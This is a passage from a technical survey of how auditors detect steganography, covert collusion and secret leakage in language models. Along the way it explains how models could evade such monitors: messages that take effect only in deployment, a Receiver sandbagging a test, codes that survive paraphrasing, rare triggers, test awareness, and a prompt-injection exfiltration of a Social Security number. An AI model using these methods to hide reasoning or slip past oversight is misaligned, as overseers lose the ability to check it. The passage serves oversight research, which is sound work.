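The bottom row matches innocent text exactly, so the divergence is zero, yet each word carries about 0.40 bits of information on the message bit. Such a table is called a *coupling*, a joint distribution with both sets of totals fixed in advance. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved in 2023 that building a perfectly secure scheme amounts to finding a coupling. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) restates their result that a perfectly secure scheme conveys the most information when its coupling has the lowest possible joint entropy. No table with the totals above carries more than 0.40 bits.

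Their scheme works on real language models. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) confirms that it is provably perfectly secure, but notes that the receiver gets some message bits wrong and that the computation is too slow for convenient use with a full vocabulary.

Wang and Moulin point out in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* that no statistical test can reliably detect a hidden message when text that carries one has the same distribution as innocent text. Word counts, trained classifiers and estimates of divergence all fail, and more samples do not help. Wang and Moulin also prove that, under a simple model in which the symbols of innocent text are independent, a perfectly secure message can grow in proportion to the length of the text.

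The impossibility applies to statistics computed from the text alone. An auditor who planted the message bit could compare it with the word and would probably notice a dependence of 0.40 bits within a few dozen runs. If the sender first encrypts the bit with a key the auditor doesn't have, that dependence disappears, as in the exclusive-or example.

### No reference for innocent reasoning

If a person hides a message in text from a known model, the auditor can calculate what innocent text would look like, because the model assigns a probability to every token. This does not work when the model itself is the sender, since its probabilities already reflect any code it has learned. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues argue that collecting innocent samples is circular, as described in the first section, and that another model cannot supply the reference either, because normal reasoning varies too much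 between models and training methods.

Auditors therefore often resort to judging whether a trace looks strange. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues reproduce a passage of reasoning from OpenAI's o3 with very odd word choices, and it is unclear whether these are a code or a harmless by-product of training. Appearance is also unreliable when a trace looks normal, because a secure code can read like ordinary text.

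Even when the reference is an earlier version of the same model, a change in the text is almost no evidence of a hidden message, because any fine-tuning shifts a model's output distribution. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) studies models maliciously fine-tuned to leak secrets from their prompts. It gives theoretical bounds and experimental evidence that such a model can hide large amounts of data while two standard measures, KL divergence and *perplexity* (how unpredictable the text is), stay within the range of ordinary fine-tuning.

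### Comparing two readers

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues avoid the need for a reference by measuring how much the text helps different readers. The auditor chooses a task with known right answers Y and a way of scoring responses, such as accuracy. Write X for the task, Z for the suspect text and V for the set of strategies a reader can use. The *generalised usable information* in the text is the improvement in the best average score that the reader can achieve:

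I_V(Z → Y | X) = (best score from X and Z) − (best score from X alone)

The result is ordinary V-information if the score is the log probability assigned to the right answer, and a gain in percentage points if the score is accuracy.

The auditor measures this gain for the Receiver, who may know the code, and for the Sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that does not. The *steganographic gap* is the Receiver's gain minus the Sentinel's. Dividing by the Receiver's gain gives the normalised gap:

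1 − I_Sentinel / I_Receiver

For example, if a reasoning trace raises the Receiver's accuracy from 50% to 90% and the Sentinel's from 50% to 60%, the Receiver gains 40 points and the Sentinel gains 10. The gap is 30 points, and the normalised gap is 0.75 because 30 is three quarters of the Receiver's gain.

This can expose even a perfectly secure code, because it does not depend on the text looking unusual. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues list three conditions:

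- The auditor can intercept the text and replay it to both readers.
- The auditor can score the readers' responses in a controlled setting, without irreversible effects in the real world.
- The hidden content affects the Receiver's behaviour during the test.

They think audits of model reasoning meet all three. The first two depend largely on engineering, but the third is an assumption about the message's purpose.

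Suppose the task is to say whether a text carries a message, half of the texts do, and the Receiver always knows which ones. The normalised gap is then 1 minus the total variation distance between innocent and message-bearing text. If the scheme is ε-secure in Cachin's sense, the gap is at least 1 − √(ε/2), with ε in nats. The gap is 1 for a perfectly hidden message and 0 for one that anybody could spot. A text can therefore contain a code even when the gap is zero, because the Sentinel may be able to read the code as well as the Receiver can.

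### Coins, ciphers and loan applications

Current models have only limited ability to reason in coded language, so Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues created the codes themselves. In one experiment, they used reinforcement learning to train versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to track a series of coin flips. The first reasoned in plain words, the second replaced "heads" and "tails" with one codeword each, and the third had two codewords for each. The version that wrote a trace then acted as Receiver, and another version acted as Sentinel. Both had to name the coin's final state without further reasoning.

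| Receiver's codewords | Sentinel's codewords | Receiver's gain | Sentinel's gain | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | None | 52 points | About 4 points | 0.92 |
| Two | None | 50 points | About 15 points | 0.70 |
| Four | Two | 52 points | 37 points | 0.29 |
| None | None | 35 points | 34 points | 0.01 |

(The two approximate gains follow from the other figures in their rows.) The Sentinel lacks two of the Receiver's codewords in both the second and third rows, but the gaps are very different. A Sentinel that knows two of the four words can probably infer the others from context. The number of unknown codewords is therefore a poor guide to how well a code hides its content, and the auditor has to measure what the Sentinel can read.

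A second experiment used Rot13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The Receiver saw the original reasoning, while the Sentinel saw a version with some or all of the words in cipher. When both were the same 14-billion-parameter model, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no cipher to 1 with every word in cipher. This mainly checks that the measure works as expected, since the researchers had made the text unreadable to the Sentinel.

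When the Sentinel was a weaker 3-billion-parameter model, the gap was negative at low levels of encoding. The weaker model solved fewer problems unaided, so legible reasoning helped it more. Such a negative gap reflects the readers' different starting points and could mask a small but real code.

The choice of task matters just as much. Rot13 leaves digits unchanged, so the Sentinel could read the answers to maths-heavy questions from the numbers. On those questions, the gap stayed below about 0.15 even when every word was in cipher. The researchers then inserted remarks such as "I am in evaluation mode" into some traces and asked both readers whether a trace contained one. On this task, the gap rose sharply as more words were in cipher. An auditor who tested only the maths answers would have passed traces whose most important sentence was unreadable.

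In a more realistic test, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher while adding a backdoor to a program. Both readers had to recover the secret input that triggers the backdoor. The gap grew as the number of training examples rose from 2,000 to 6,000. It was smaller for Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on the more advanced GPT-5, perhaps because models from the same family behave similarly, or because GPT-5 has stricter guardrails. The most capable model available is therefore not always the best Sentinel.

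In the last experiment, a model wrote summaries of loan applications and then decided each case from its summary alone. The applicant's nationality fully determined the decision in the data, but training penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to signal the decision through the summary's positive or negative tone, a cue that anyone can read. It decided about 90% of cases correctly, compared with the roughly 70% possible from the applicants' finances alone.

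With a summary in hand, the trained model and an ordinary Sentinel both predicted the loan decision 88% of the time. The normalised gap was −1.00, which means that the Sentinel gained twice as much from the summary as the Receiver did, again because it started lower. When the task was to name the applicant's nationality, neither reader gained anything, and the researchers report a gap of zero. (The formula actually gives zero divided by zero.)

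Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues conclude that the tone was an encoding but not steganography, since any capable reader could use it. That fits the informational sense of concealment, but it would not reassure a regulator, because the summaries let an unlawful criterion drive the decisions without stating it. A measure of who can read the text does not detect that. The paper also cites earlier work in which a model switched from an open cue like this one to a private code after much longer training, so the result may describe only an early stage.

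### Weaker Sentinels and delayed effects

A positive gap shows that the Receiver got more out of the text than the Sentinel did. This may be because the text contains a code, or because the Sentinel is a worse reader. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues prove this with a small example. Let Z be a fair bit, 0 or 1, plus some random noise. A Receiver that guesses 1 whenever Z exceeds one half is right 69% of the time. A Sentinel that can only guess 1 is right 50% of the time. The gap is 19 points and the normalised gap is 1, even though nothing is hidden.

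The researchers recommend repeating the test with Sentinels of varying ability, since a gap that persists against very capable ones is better evidence of a code. The gap also depends on how the auditor questions the Sentinel. In the coin-flip task, when the Sentinel had more time to reason about the trace, the gap shrank and the Sentinel stated the meaning of the codewords more often. Part of the original gap had come from making it answer at once. The researchers acknowledge that auditors cannot tell from even a persistent gap whether a model is encoding deliberately or using private shorthand it picked up in training.

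The opposite error arises if the Receiver deliberately underperforms, which a model that recognises the test could do by ignoring the hidden content and answering as the Sentinel would. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues argue that this is difficult, because ignoring the reasoning altogether would look suspicious and matching the Sentinel requires knowing how capable it is. Keeping the Sentinel's identity secret would make matching it harder, but a model might still guess roughly what an ordinary reader could work out.

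Messages that take effect later are a more basic problem. Suppose the hidden content is the exclusive or of the right answer and some bit missing from the test, such as whether a particular file exists on the company's server. During the test, even a Receiver with the key learns nothing useful, so the gap is exactly zero. In deployment, the Receiver checks for the file and recovers the answer. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues prove that such a case exists for any testing context. The missing bit could also be whether the model believes it is being tested.

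A second theorem shows that, for any finite list of tasks, some message produces a gap of zero on all of them and a positive gap on a task outside the list. The proof uses an encrypted message unrelated to everything on the list. A watermark that identifies the company behind a text is a harmless real-world example, because it is hidden information that helps with no task the auditor is likely to set.

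Under the same theory, if the readers are well matched and the message is encrypted, a zero gap means that the message is useless for every task on the list. Each added task therefore reduces what a sender can hide. For example, an auditor worried about sabotaged code can test whether the message helps with sabotage, and a zero gap is then evidence against that threat under the conditions tested.

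### Paraphrasing and retraining

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has used a different test, which needs no Sentinel. According to Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, no other frontier laboratory had publicly reported evaluations to rule out encoded reasoning. The test has three steps:

1. Collect reasoning traces that led to correct answers, and have another language model paraphrase them.
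2. Fine-tune one copy of the original base model on the unaltered traces and another copy on the paraphrases.
3. Compare the two copies on new problems. If the copy trained on paraphrases does clearly worse, the original wording may have carried something useful.

Anthropic first tried this test on maths reasoning from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the two copies scored almost the same. Anthropic later used it to evaluate Claude Opus 4.6.

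Either outcome has an innocent and a worrying explanation. Equal scores could mean that there was no code, that the paraphrases preserved one, or that neither copy learned it from the examples. A lower score for the paraphrase-trained copy could mean that the paraphraser destroyed a code, dropped legitimate steps, or produced text that is harder to learn from.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues tested how well paraphrasing removes codes. They trained models to signal an applicant's nationality in loan summaries using six simple codes. A decoder that knew the code then predicted the loan decision, which depended on nationality. It was right every time on the original summaries. The table shows its accuracy after a mild paraphrase, using instructions adapted from Anthropic's, and after an aggressive one meant to disrupt every possible code. The last column gives the steganographic gap on the original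 summaries.

| What carried the code | Mild paraphrase | Aggressive paraphrase | Gap before paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters in headings | 100% | 61% | 52 points |
| Style of lists | 96% | 74% | 34 points |
| One choice between synonyms | 84% | 38% | 28 points |
| Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% | 27 points |
| Invented categories of risk | 100% | 95% | 48 points |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% | 28 points |

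The mild paraphrase fully removed only one code. The last two codes survived almost intact because they lie in the meaning of the text, which a good paraphrase has to preserve. The text in the third row also still carries some information about the decision if the two decisions are equally common, because a reader who reversed every answer would be right 62% of the time instead of 38%.

The aggressive paraphrase also damaged the content. It changed relevant facts in 16% of summaries, as judged by a language model, for example by turning yearly expenses into monthly ones. Paraphrasing summaries with no code lowered a reader's accuracy on applications that deserved rejection from 67% to 59%. In Anthropic's test, such damage could look like evidence of a code.

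An auditor can still use a null result to limit how much a code could have contributed, by assuming that paraphrasing removes at least some fraction of any code's benefit. If that fraction is a fifth, a 1-point drop in accuracy means that a code contributed at most about 5 points. But the mild paraphrase removed none of the benefit of three of the six codes above, so this method sets no limit for codes like those.

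These results show that paraphrasing can fail, but they don't measure how often it fails in practice. The researchers planted the codes by training on explicit examples, and codes that emerge on their own may be less robust. Loan summaries also allow more choice in content and tone than mathematical proofs do.

The steganographic gap was positive for all six codes, but its size is not always reliable. The expected gap was about 30 points, since a Sentinel could reach roughly 70% accuracy from the applicants' finances. The gap in the first row was well above this, largely because an unfamiliar writing style lowered the Sentinel's accuracy. When the Sentinel first rewrote each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, which reduces the gap to 35 points. The comparison covers only summaries with a code, so it does not show how often the procedure would raise a false alarm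 on summaries without one. The researchers also knew which decision the code affected, whereas an auditor would have to guess.

### Probing the sender

An auditor with access to a model's activations can look for signs that the model is preparing to send a message, instead of looking for the message itself. Westphal, Navaie and Rosas placed random secrets in prompts and trained linear probes to read them from the later layers of both the original models and versions fine-tuned to leak the secrets covertly. The probes were up to 33% more accurate on the fine-tuned models. The difference persisted even when an observer without the key could not recover the secret from the output, so an auditor can obtain this evidence without breaking the code.

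The original model is an essential control because the activations of both models almost certainly retain the secret from the prompt. Fine-tuning only makes the secret easier to read in the layers that prepare the output. This is a change in usable information, which an ideal estimate of mutual information would not detect.

The auditor needs a trustworthy earlier version of the model and has to plant the kind of secret that triggers the leak. Fine-tuning for an innocent purpose could also make a secret easier to read, for instance by teaching the model to check the format of passwords. A model fine-tuned on similar prompts without a code would be a useful second control. A null result from linear probes is weak evidence, since the earlier experiments by Westphal, Douglas and colleagues showed that hidden messages can survive in joint structure that simple probes miss.

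When agents suspected of collusion belong to different companies, the auditor cannot see their activations. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes to detect collusion from the agents' messages, tool calls and timing. The main signal is the mutual information between what an agent writes and a relevant outcome, such as which company wins an auction, measured across many repeated runs. The detector would combine this with permutation tests and other statistics, and would set its alarm threshold using runs without collusion.

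The proposal assumes that this mutual information is close to zero when agents are honest. But in an honest auction, the bids determine the winner, so an agent's output and the outcome depend on each other anyway. Setting the threshold using honest runs can account for this if those runs closely resemble the audited runs.

Ghanem also derives that any such detector's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most √(ε/2), where ε is the divergence in nats. If colluders keep the divergence below 0.005 nats per decision, the monitor's detection rate on each decision can therefore be at most 5 percentage points above its false-alarm rate. Ghanem infers that colluders who patiently signal at a low rate will escape detection. That is true of a single decision, but the divergence accumulates across decisions, as it does for Cachin's prisoners. Over 1,000 independent decisions it could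 reach 5 nats, and the bound would no longer limit the monitor.

The paper proposes an experiment but provides no evidence yet that mutual information across runs can detect collusion. Its results tables give the detector a nearly perfect score of 0.99 against known codes and lower scores against colluders who adapt. According to a note in the paper, all these values are "illustrative placeholders" and not measurements.

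## Claims that a model leaks secrets

A model can leak secrets from its prompt, such as a password in a user's files, or from its training data. An auditor can easily sample prompt secrets by putting a new random secret in the prompt for every run. A secret in the training data does not vary within one model, so the auditor must plant many secrets or train many models.

### One output in a thousand

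Suppose a model has a random 128-bit key in its prompt and prints it in one output in 1,000, while its other outputs do not depend on the key. Someone who sees one output has a 0.001 chance of learning all 128 bits and otherwise learns nothing, so the mutual information between the key and an output is about 0.13 bits. The mutual information is also about 0.13 bits for a second model that never prints the key, but includes one word in each output that correctly indicates the key's first bit 71% of the time.

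The two models pose very different risks. An attacker who sees one output from the first model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing the key, and with 1,000 outputs the chance rises to 63%. With one output from the second model, the chance is 1.4 in 2¹²⁸, and even unlimited outputs would reveal only one bit.

Rare disclosures are also easy to miss. A test of 1,000 outputs from the first model has a 37% chance of containing no key, in which case no statistic computed from those outputs can detect the leak. The auditor needs about 3,000 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing the key at least once. If none of them contains it, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that, under similar prompts, the model prints the key in a form the search recognises less than once in 1,000 outputs. A service that produces a million outputs a day could still print the key almost 1,000 times a day. An auditor who can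 see token probabilities can do better by calculating, at each point in an answer, how likely the model was to start writing the key.

### Measuring the chance of a correct guess

The computer scientist Geoffrey Smith proposed a measure that separates the two models. *Min-entropy leakage* compares an attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try before and after seeing the output:

min-entropy leakage = log₂ (chance after / chance before)

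For the model that sometimes prints the key, the attacker's chance of guessing the key rises from 2⁻¹²⁸ to about 2⁻¹⁰, so the leakage is about 118 bits. For the model that hints at the first bit, the leakage is 0.5 bits. The 118-bit figure means little without the key's length. A 256-bit key printed equally often would give a leakage of 246 bits, although the attacker's chance would still be 1 in 1,000. An auditor should therefore report that chance as well.

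Mutual information can also differ between systems that are equally vulnerable to a single guess. *Quantitative Notions of Leakage for One-try Attacks* (Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2009) compares two systems with three equally likely secrets. Both output the right secret two thirds of the time, so both double the attacker's chance of guessing it in one try and have a min-entropy leakage of 1 bit. When the first system is wrong, it outputs one of the other two values at random. The second has only one possible wrong output for each secret, different for all three, so the attacker can always rule out one value. Its mutual information is 0.67 bits, against 0.33 for the first, but the extra information helps only an attacker who gets a second guess.

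Min-entropy leakage can be zero even when the output reveals information about a secret. Suppose 10% of users have a medical condition, and an assistant mentions diet to 60% of them but to only 10% of everyone else. A mention of diet raises the probability that a user has the condition from 10% to 40%. "No condition" is still the best guess for every user, so the chance of guessing correctly does not change and the min-entropy leakage is zero. The mutual information, however, is 0.09 bits.

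Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, close this gap with *maximal leakage*. It is the largest increase in the chance of a correct guess for any target that depends on the secret, again as a logarithm. The formula takes each possible output, finds its highest probability under any secret, and adds these up:

maximal leakage = log₂ Σ (over outputs) max (over secrets) p(output | secret)

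In the medical example, the highest probabilities are 0.6 for a mention of diet and 0.9 for no mention. They add up to 1.5, which gives 0.58 bits. Whatever an attacker wants to know, the output can raise the chance of guessing it by a factor of at most 1.5. For instance, if users fall into ten equally common groups and only one group has the condition, the chance of guessing a user's group reaches this limit, rising from 10% to 15%.

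Issa and colleagues prove that the same limit holds if the attacker gets several guesses or picks the target after seeing the output. Maximal leakage is at least the mutual information and at most the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. It depends on which secrets are possible but not on how likely each one is. Braun and colleagues had earlier shown that the same sum is the worst case of Smith's measure, which occurs when all secrets are equally likely. The two measures therefore agree when the auditor chooses the planted secret uniformly at random.

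Min-entropy leakage suits an auditor who is worried about one particular secret and knows its distribution. Maximal leakage is safer if the attacker's aim is unknown.

### Estimating leakage from trial runs

In *Statistical Measurement of Information Leakage*, Chatzikokolakis, Chothia and Guha run a system many times with random secrets and estimate the probability of each output given each secret. They then find the distribution of secrets that would maximize the mutual information between secrets and outputs. They subtract the plug-in bias and check whether the result exceeds what chance would produce. For reliable results, the number of runs should be well above the number of secrets times the number of possible outputs.

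One test of the method used Mixminion, an anonymous email relay that shuffles messages so that observers can't link senders to recipients. The secret was the order in which three messages arrived. Over 1,000 runs, the estimated leak from the order in which they left was 0.023 bits, which a relay with no leak could easily produce. A later test used 10,000 runs and also recorded the number and size of the data packets, which gave 436 different outputs. The corrected estimate was 0.025 bits, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.041, so the data are consistent with either no leak or a small one.

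Chatzikokolakis and colleagues warn that sampling works poorly for any measure that treats a tiny chance of total disclosure as much worse than none. Min-entropy leakage is such a measure. For the 128-bit key, the leakage is 118 bits if the model prints the key once in 1,000 outputs, 108 bits if once in a million, 98 bits if once in a billion, and zero if never. An evaluator who sees no key in a few thousand outputs cannot tell which of the last three cases is true.

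*F-BLEAU* trains classifiers to estimate the lowest error rate any attacker could achieve when guessing the secret, and min-entropy leakage can be calculated from that rate. A classifier based on counting can only guess at random when an output is absent from its training data. A nearest-neighbour classifier uses the secret that produced the most similar known output.

| Simulated system | Runs needed, counting | Runs needed, nearest neighbour |
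|---|---|---|
| 100 secrets, 10,000 outputs; similar outputs share secrets | 35,016 | 333 |
| 100 secrets, 100 outputs; random probabilities | 10,070 | 10,070 |
| 2 secrets, 10,000 outputs; neighbouring outputs have different secrets | 22,908 | 29,863 |

A "no free lunch" theorem explains why neither method is always better. Averaged over all possible systems, every learning method, including random guessing, does equally well on outputs it has not seen. An auditor of a language model almost never sees the same long answer twice, so the estimate depends on a measure of similarity between texts. A synonym code resembles the last row of the table, because "begin" and "start" are similar but stand for opposite bits.

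Maximal leakage is no easier to estimate. Issa and colleagues show that the auditor must know a lower bound on the probability of the rarest secret, and that the number of samples needed is inversely proportional to that bound. For a random 128-bit key, each possible key has probability 2⁻¹²⁸.

As with probes, a classifier's success on new data can demonstrate a leak, but its failure cannot exclude one.

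### Upper bounds on a leak

An upper bound can rule out a large leak. The simplest one is the entropy of the output, given the rest of the prompt. An assistant that can answer only "yes" or "no" leaks at most 1 bit per answer, no matter how it encodes the secret.

For free text, the auditor can use any predictor that sees the rest of the prompt but not the secret, and measure its average loss (cross-entropy) on the model's answers. The cap depends on this loss, so a poor predictor makes the cap too high but, apart from sampling error, never too low.

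The cap is usually far too high to be useful. If the predictor's loss is about 1 bit per token, the cap for a 500-token answer is 500 bits, enough for fifteen 32-bit secrets. The cap would exclude a 32-bit leak only if the loss fell below 0.064 bits per token, which is unrealistic for ordinary prose. Most of the 500 bits come from innocent choices of wording, but the cap does not distinguish these choices from an encoded secret.

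An auditor who can read the model's token probabilities can remove much of this randomness that is unrelated to the secret. For each answer, the auditor takes the logarithm of its probability given the real prompt and subtracts the logarithm of its probability when a randomly chosen decoy replaces the secret. On average, this difference is at least as large as the mutual information. If the secret doesn't affect the model's answers, the difference is zero instead of 500 bits.

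If the upper bound were 0.13 bits, then by Fano's inequality an attacker who saw one output would have at most about a 1 in 900 chance of recovering a 128-bit key. But the auditor has to use a sample to estimate the average difference. If the model prints the key in about one of every 1,000 outputs, those outputs account for almost all of the average, and a sample of 1,000 may not include any of them.

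*CLUB* (2020) proposes a related bound that compares true pairs of secret and output with shuffled ones:

CLUB = average of log p(output | secret) over true pairs − the same average over shuffled pairs

For the secret bit and the word "begin" or "start", the first average is −0.81 bits and the second is −1.21 bits. CLUB is the difference, 0.40 bits, which is about twice the true mutual information of 0.19 bits.

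CLUB is an upper bound when it uses the system's real probabilities, but it may not be when a network has to learn them. If the network learns nothing and assigns each output the same probability whatever the secret is, the two averages are equal and CLUB is zero, even if every output contains the whole key. Failed training would therefore make a leaking model appear to leak nothing, whereas a bad predictor in the cross-entropy cap only raises the cap.

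An engineer can also limit leakage by design. *Local differential privacy* guarantees that changing the secret changes the probability of any output by at most a fixed factor. Issa and colleagues note that this guarantee also limits maximal leakage, although some researchers consider the requirement too pessimistic.

### Secrets in the prompt

In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) planted random numbers in the prompts of eight commercial models and told the models to keep the numbers private. All 160 direct requests for the number failed. The researchers then gave the models harmless tasks, such as listing two-digit numbers. They collected ten responses for each of 1,000 secrets per task and trained decoders to predict the secret from the responses.

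A random two-digit number has 6.64 bits of entropy. Subtracting the decoder's average loss from this gives a lower bound on the leak, as with the planted secrets described earlier. The table shows the results for five of the models.

| Model | Uncertainty left | Implied leak | Digits guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 bits | 6.10 bits | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.06 bits | 4.58 bits | 100% |
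| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.94 bits | 3.70 bits | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.09 bits | 3.55 bits | 99.5% |
| Grok 4 | 5.21 bits | 1.43 bits | 94.5% |

The second and third columns understate the leak. A decoder that is always right leaves no uncertainty about the secret, so the 2.06 bits for Claude Opus 4.6 must reflect decoders that gave the right answer too low a probability. For Grok 4, applying Fano's inequality to the decoders' accuracy gives about 5.7 bits, four times the figure in the table.

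However, each figure is the best over 18 kinds of prompt and several decoders, and picking the best result exaggerates leaks. This matters most for the models that leaked least. GPT-5.4 nano left 6.62 bits of uncertainty and Grok 4.1 Fast left 6.52, and selection alone might explain why both are slightly below 6.64.

Fairoze and colleagues trace much of the leak to *suppression*, the models' tendency to avoid writing the secret number. Suppose a model lists random two-digit numbers but never the secret one. Each number carries only 0.014 bits about the secret, because it rules out one value in 100. After about 700 numbers, however, the secret is very probably the only value that has not appeared. Searching the text for the secret would not detect this leak, because the secret never appears there.

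Two further results support this explanation. When the prompt contained several numbers, the decoder recovered only the protected one. Stronger instructions to keep the number private also raised the decoder's digit accuracy on Claude Opus 4.6 from 5% to 64%. Across the eight models, suppression and leakage had a rank correlation of 0.95, but this mainly reflects the gap between models that leak and models that barely do.

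Longer secrets were harder to recover. The decoder recovered all four digits of a secret number from Claude Opus 4.6 in 82% of cases when each prompt built on the digits already found, and in 44% with fixed prompts. The attacker has to know the secret's length, and almost nothing leaked with open-ended or multi-turn prompts. The experiment therefore shows that a model can leak a secret even when it refuses to reveal it, but does not show that passwords leak in ordinary conversations.

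Leaks of personal information were weaker. Fairoze and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 randomly selected facts about a fictional user, such as health conditions, and asked it to do routine writing tasks. A language model judge searched the text for each fact and detected 8.2% of those that were in the prompt, with a false-alarm rate of 2.4%. At the same false-alarm rate, a classifier trained on Claude's outputs detected 14.0%. The classifier could sometimes detect facts that the text never mentioned, but the test covered only one user profile.

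An attacker who can influence the prompt can do much more. In another experiment, the researchers placed a nine-digit US Social Security number in the files of a personal assistant. None of 350 direct requests to each model revealed any of it. When injected instructions told the model to encode each digit as a number of exclamation marks, the researchers recovered the whole number in 52 of 70 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A simple text filter would have caught Claude in 69 of the 70 trials, because it also wrote the number openly while working out the code, which Gemini never did.

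Choi and colleagues (2025) audit prompts with *canaries*, recognisable strings planted for an auditor to look for later. According to Fairoze and colleagues, the method uses queries designed to extract the canaries and compares the worst leak with a theoretical privacy limit. It treats a refusal as successful protection, so it would miss a leak through suppression.

A leakage figure in bits may not measure how much of the secret escaped. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) studies attacks that try to extract a developer's hidden instructions, and counts an attack as successful if the recovered text is similar enough to the original. It estimates the mutual information between what the attacker observes and whether the attack succeeds. Because success is a yes-or-no variable, the mutual information can't exceed 1 bit, even if the attacker obtains thousands of bits of instructions.

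### Secrets in the training data

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures memorisation by compression. A text to which a model gives probability p can be encoded in about −log₂ p bits. The paper compares this length with the length under a reference model that captures the general patterns in the data, and counts the bits saved as *unintended memorisation*. The reference model is necessary because a model may complete "2¹⁰⁰ =" by doing the arithmetic, without having memorised the answer.

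Random strings make the measurement exact because they contain no general patterns to learn. The researchers used strings of 64 tokens, each drawn evenly from 2,048 possibilities, so every string has 704 bits of entropy. Random strings also make it possible to test a single trained model. If a model was never exposed to a given string, the chance that it shortens the string's code by 20 bits or more is at most 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. If the model compresses even one canary from 704 to 684 bits, that is therefore strong evidence that information about the canary reached the model.

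Morris and colleagues trained small models on larger and larger sets of random strings until the total number of memorised bits stopped rising. The models memorised about 3.6 bits per parameter. Increasing the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. These figures are lower bounds on capacity, because models might memorise more with better training.

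The number of bits a model stores per parameter depends on the set-up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found 0.78 bits in another family of small transformers. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured up to 2.00 bits per parameter in adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that developers train on top of an existing model.

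Some of the adapter readings of zero had little to do with capacity. A model trained on ordinary language assigns low probability to random tokens, and Qwen2.5-0.5B initially needed 1,068 bits to encode a string that contains only 704. Training on the largest dataset taught the adapter what random tokens look like, which lowered this to about 840 bits even for strings outside the training data. The method counts only savings below 704 bits, so it recorded no memorisation and would have missed any string that the adapter had partly learned.

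A model's capacity is little help in judging whether it has memorised a particular secret. If the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter holds for a model with 8 billion parameters, the model can store about 29 billion bits. That averages only 0.002 bits per token over 15 trillion training tokens, but the model could still store a 128-bit key, which would take up about four billionths of its capacity.

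Morris and colleagues also compared two common privacy tests on models trained on web text. In an *extraction* test, the auditor gives the model the start of a training text and checks whether it produces the rest. In a *membership* test, the auditor already has the whole text and uses the model's loss to judge whether it was in the training data. Inferring membership was always easier than extracting text. In some cases, the membership test scored 0.97 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) while the extraction rate was zero.

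Extraction can also suggest memorisation where there is none. When the training set was large, the models completed training texts no more often than texts they had never seen, so the successes came from general knowledge of language. An auditor measuring the extraction rate should therefore subtract the completion rate for comparable texts outside the training data. Long random canaries avoid this problem because a model has almost no chance of completing one it has not seen.

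Membership tests became less accurate as the training data grew relative to the model's capacity. A formula fitted to this decline was close in most of its predictions when checked on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. For models trained on at least 100 tokens per parameter, as current ones are, it predicts a score of 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

That prediction applies to an average text that appears only once in the data. A password copied into hundreds of files may be much easier to detect and extract, so an auditor should repeat each canary about as often as the real secrets are likely to appear.

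## What an audit can get wrong with a good estimator

An estimate of mutual information describes the runs the auditor collected. The consistency checks that Abdelaleem and colleagues recommend can show that the sample is too small for the estimator, but not that it contains the wrong prompts or that the model behaved differently because it suspected a test.

### Triggers that no test prompt contains

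Suppose a developer has trained a model to encode an 8-bit secret in its answer only when the prompt contains a certain three-word phrase. If no audit prompt contains the phrase, the answers are independent of the secret, so the true mutual information over those prompts is zero. An estimate of zero is then correct, even though the model can reveal the secret. Running the same prompts a million more times would expose a model that discloses a secret at random in one answer in 1,000, but it would not expose this one. The auditor also cannot try every phrase, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹² three-word phrases.

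Sampling prompts from real use is better but does not solve the problem, because mutual information is an average over the auditor's prompts and an attacker can choose others. If the phrase occurs in one real conversation in 100,000, the average leak is 0.00008 bits per conversation, but an attacker who knows the phrase can use it every time and receive all 8 bits.

A model could also misbehave at random, but so rarely that a test would probably miss it. Anthropic tested whether models can act at a chosen low rate for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, its published account of the model's abilities and risks. It told models to take a harmless action, such as naming a variable "foo", in 1% of coding tasks. With 4,000 samples per setting, a model that followed the instruction would take the action about 40 times.

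| Model | No help | Random identifier in the prompt | Suggested method for choosing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0 | 2 | 18 |

All three models also scored zero when they had to devise their own method, and when the only source of randomness was the variety of the tasks. Without help, Mythos Preview typically reasoned that a 1% chance almost certainly meant "no", so it answered "no" every time. These zeros are informative because a true rate of 1% would almost never produce them. But they are not evidence against triggers, because a model that waits for a trigger does not need to make random choices.

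### A model that suspects a test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models before their release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This weakens a null result, but it does not show that the test results were wrong, because the model may have considered the possibility without believing it or acting on it.

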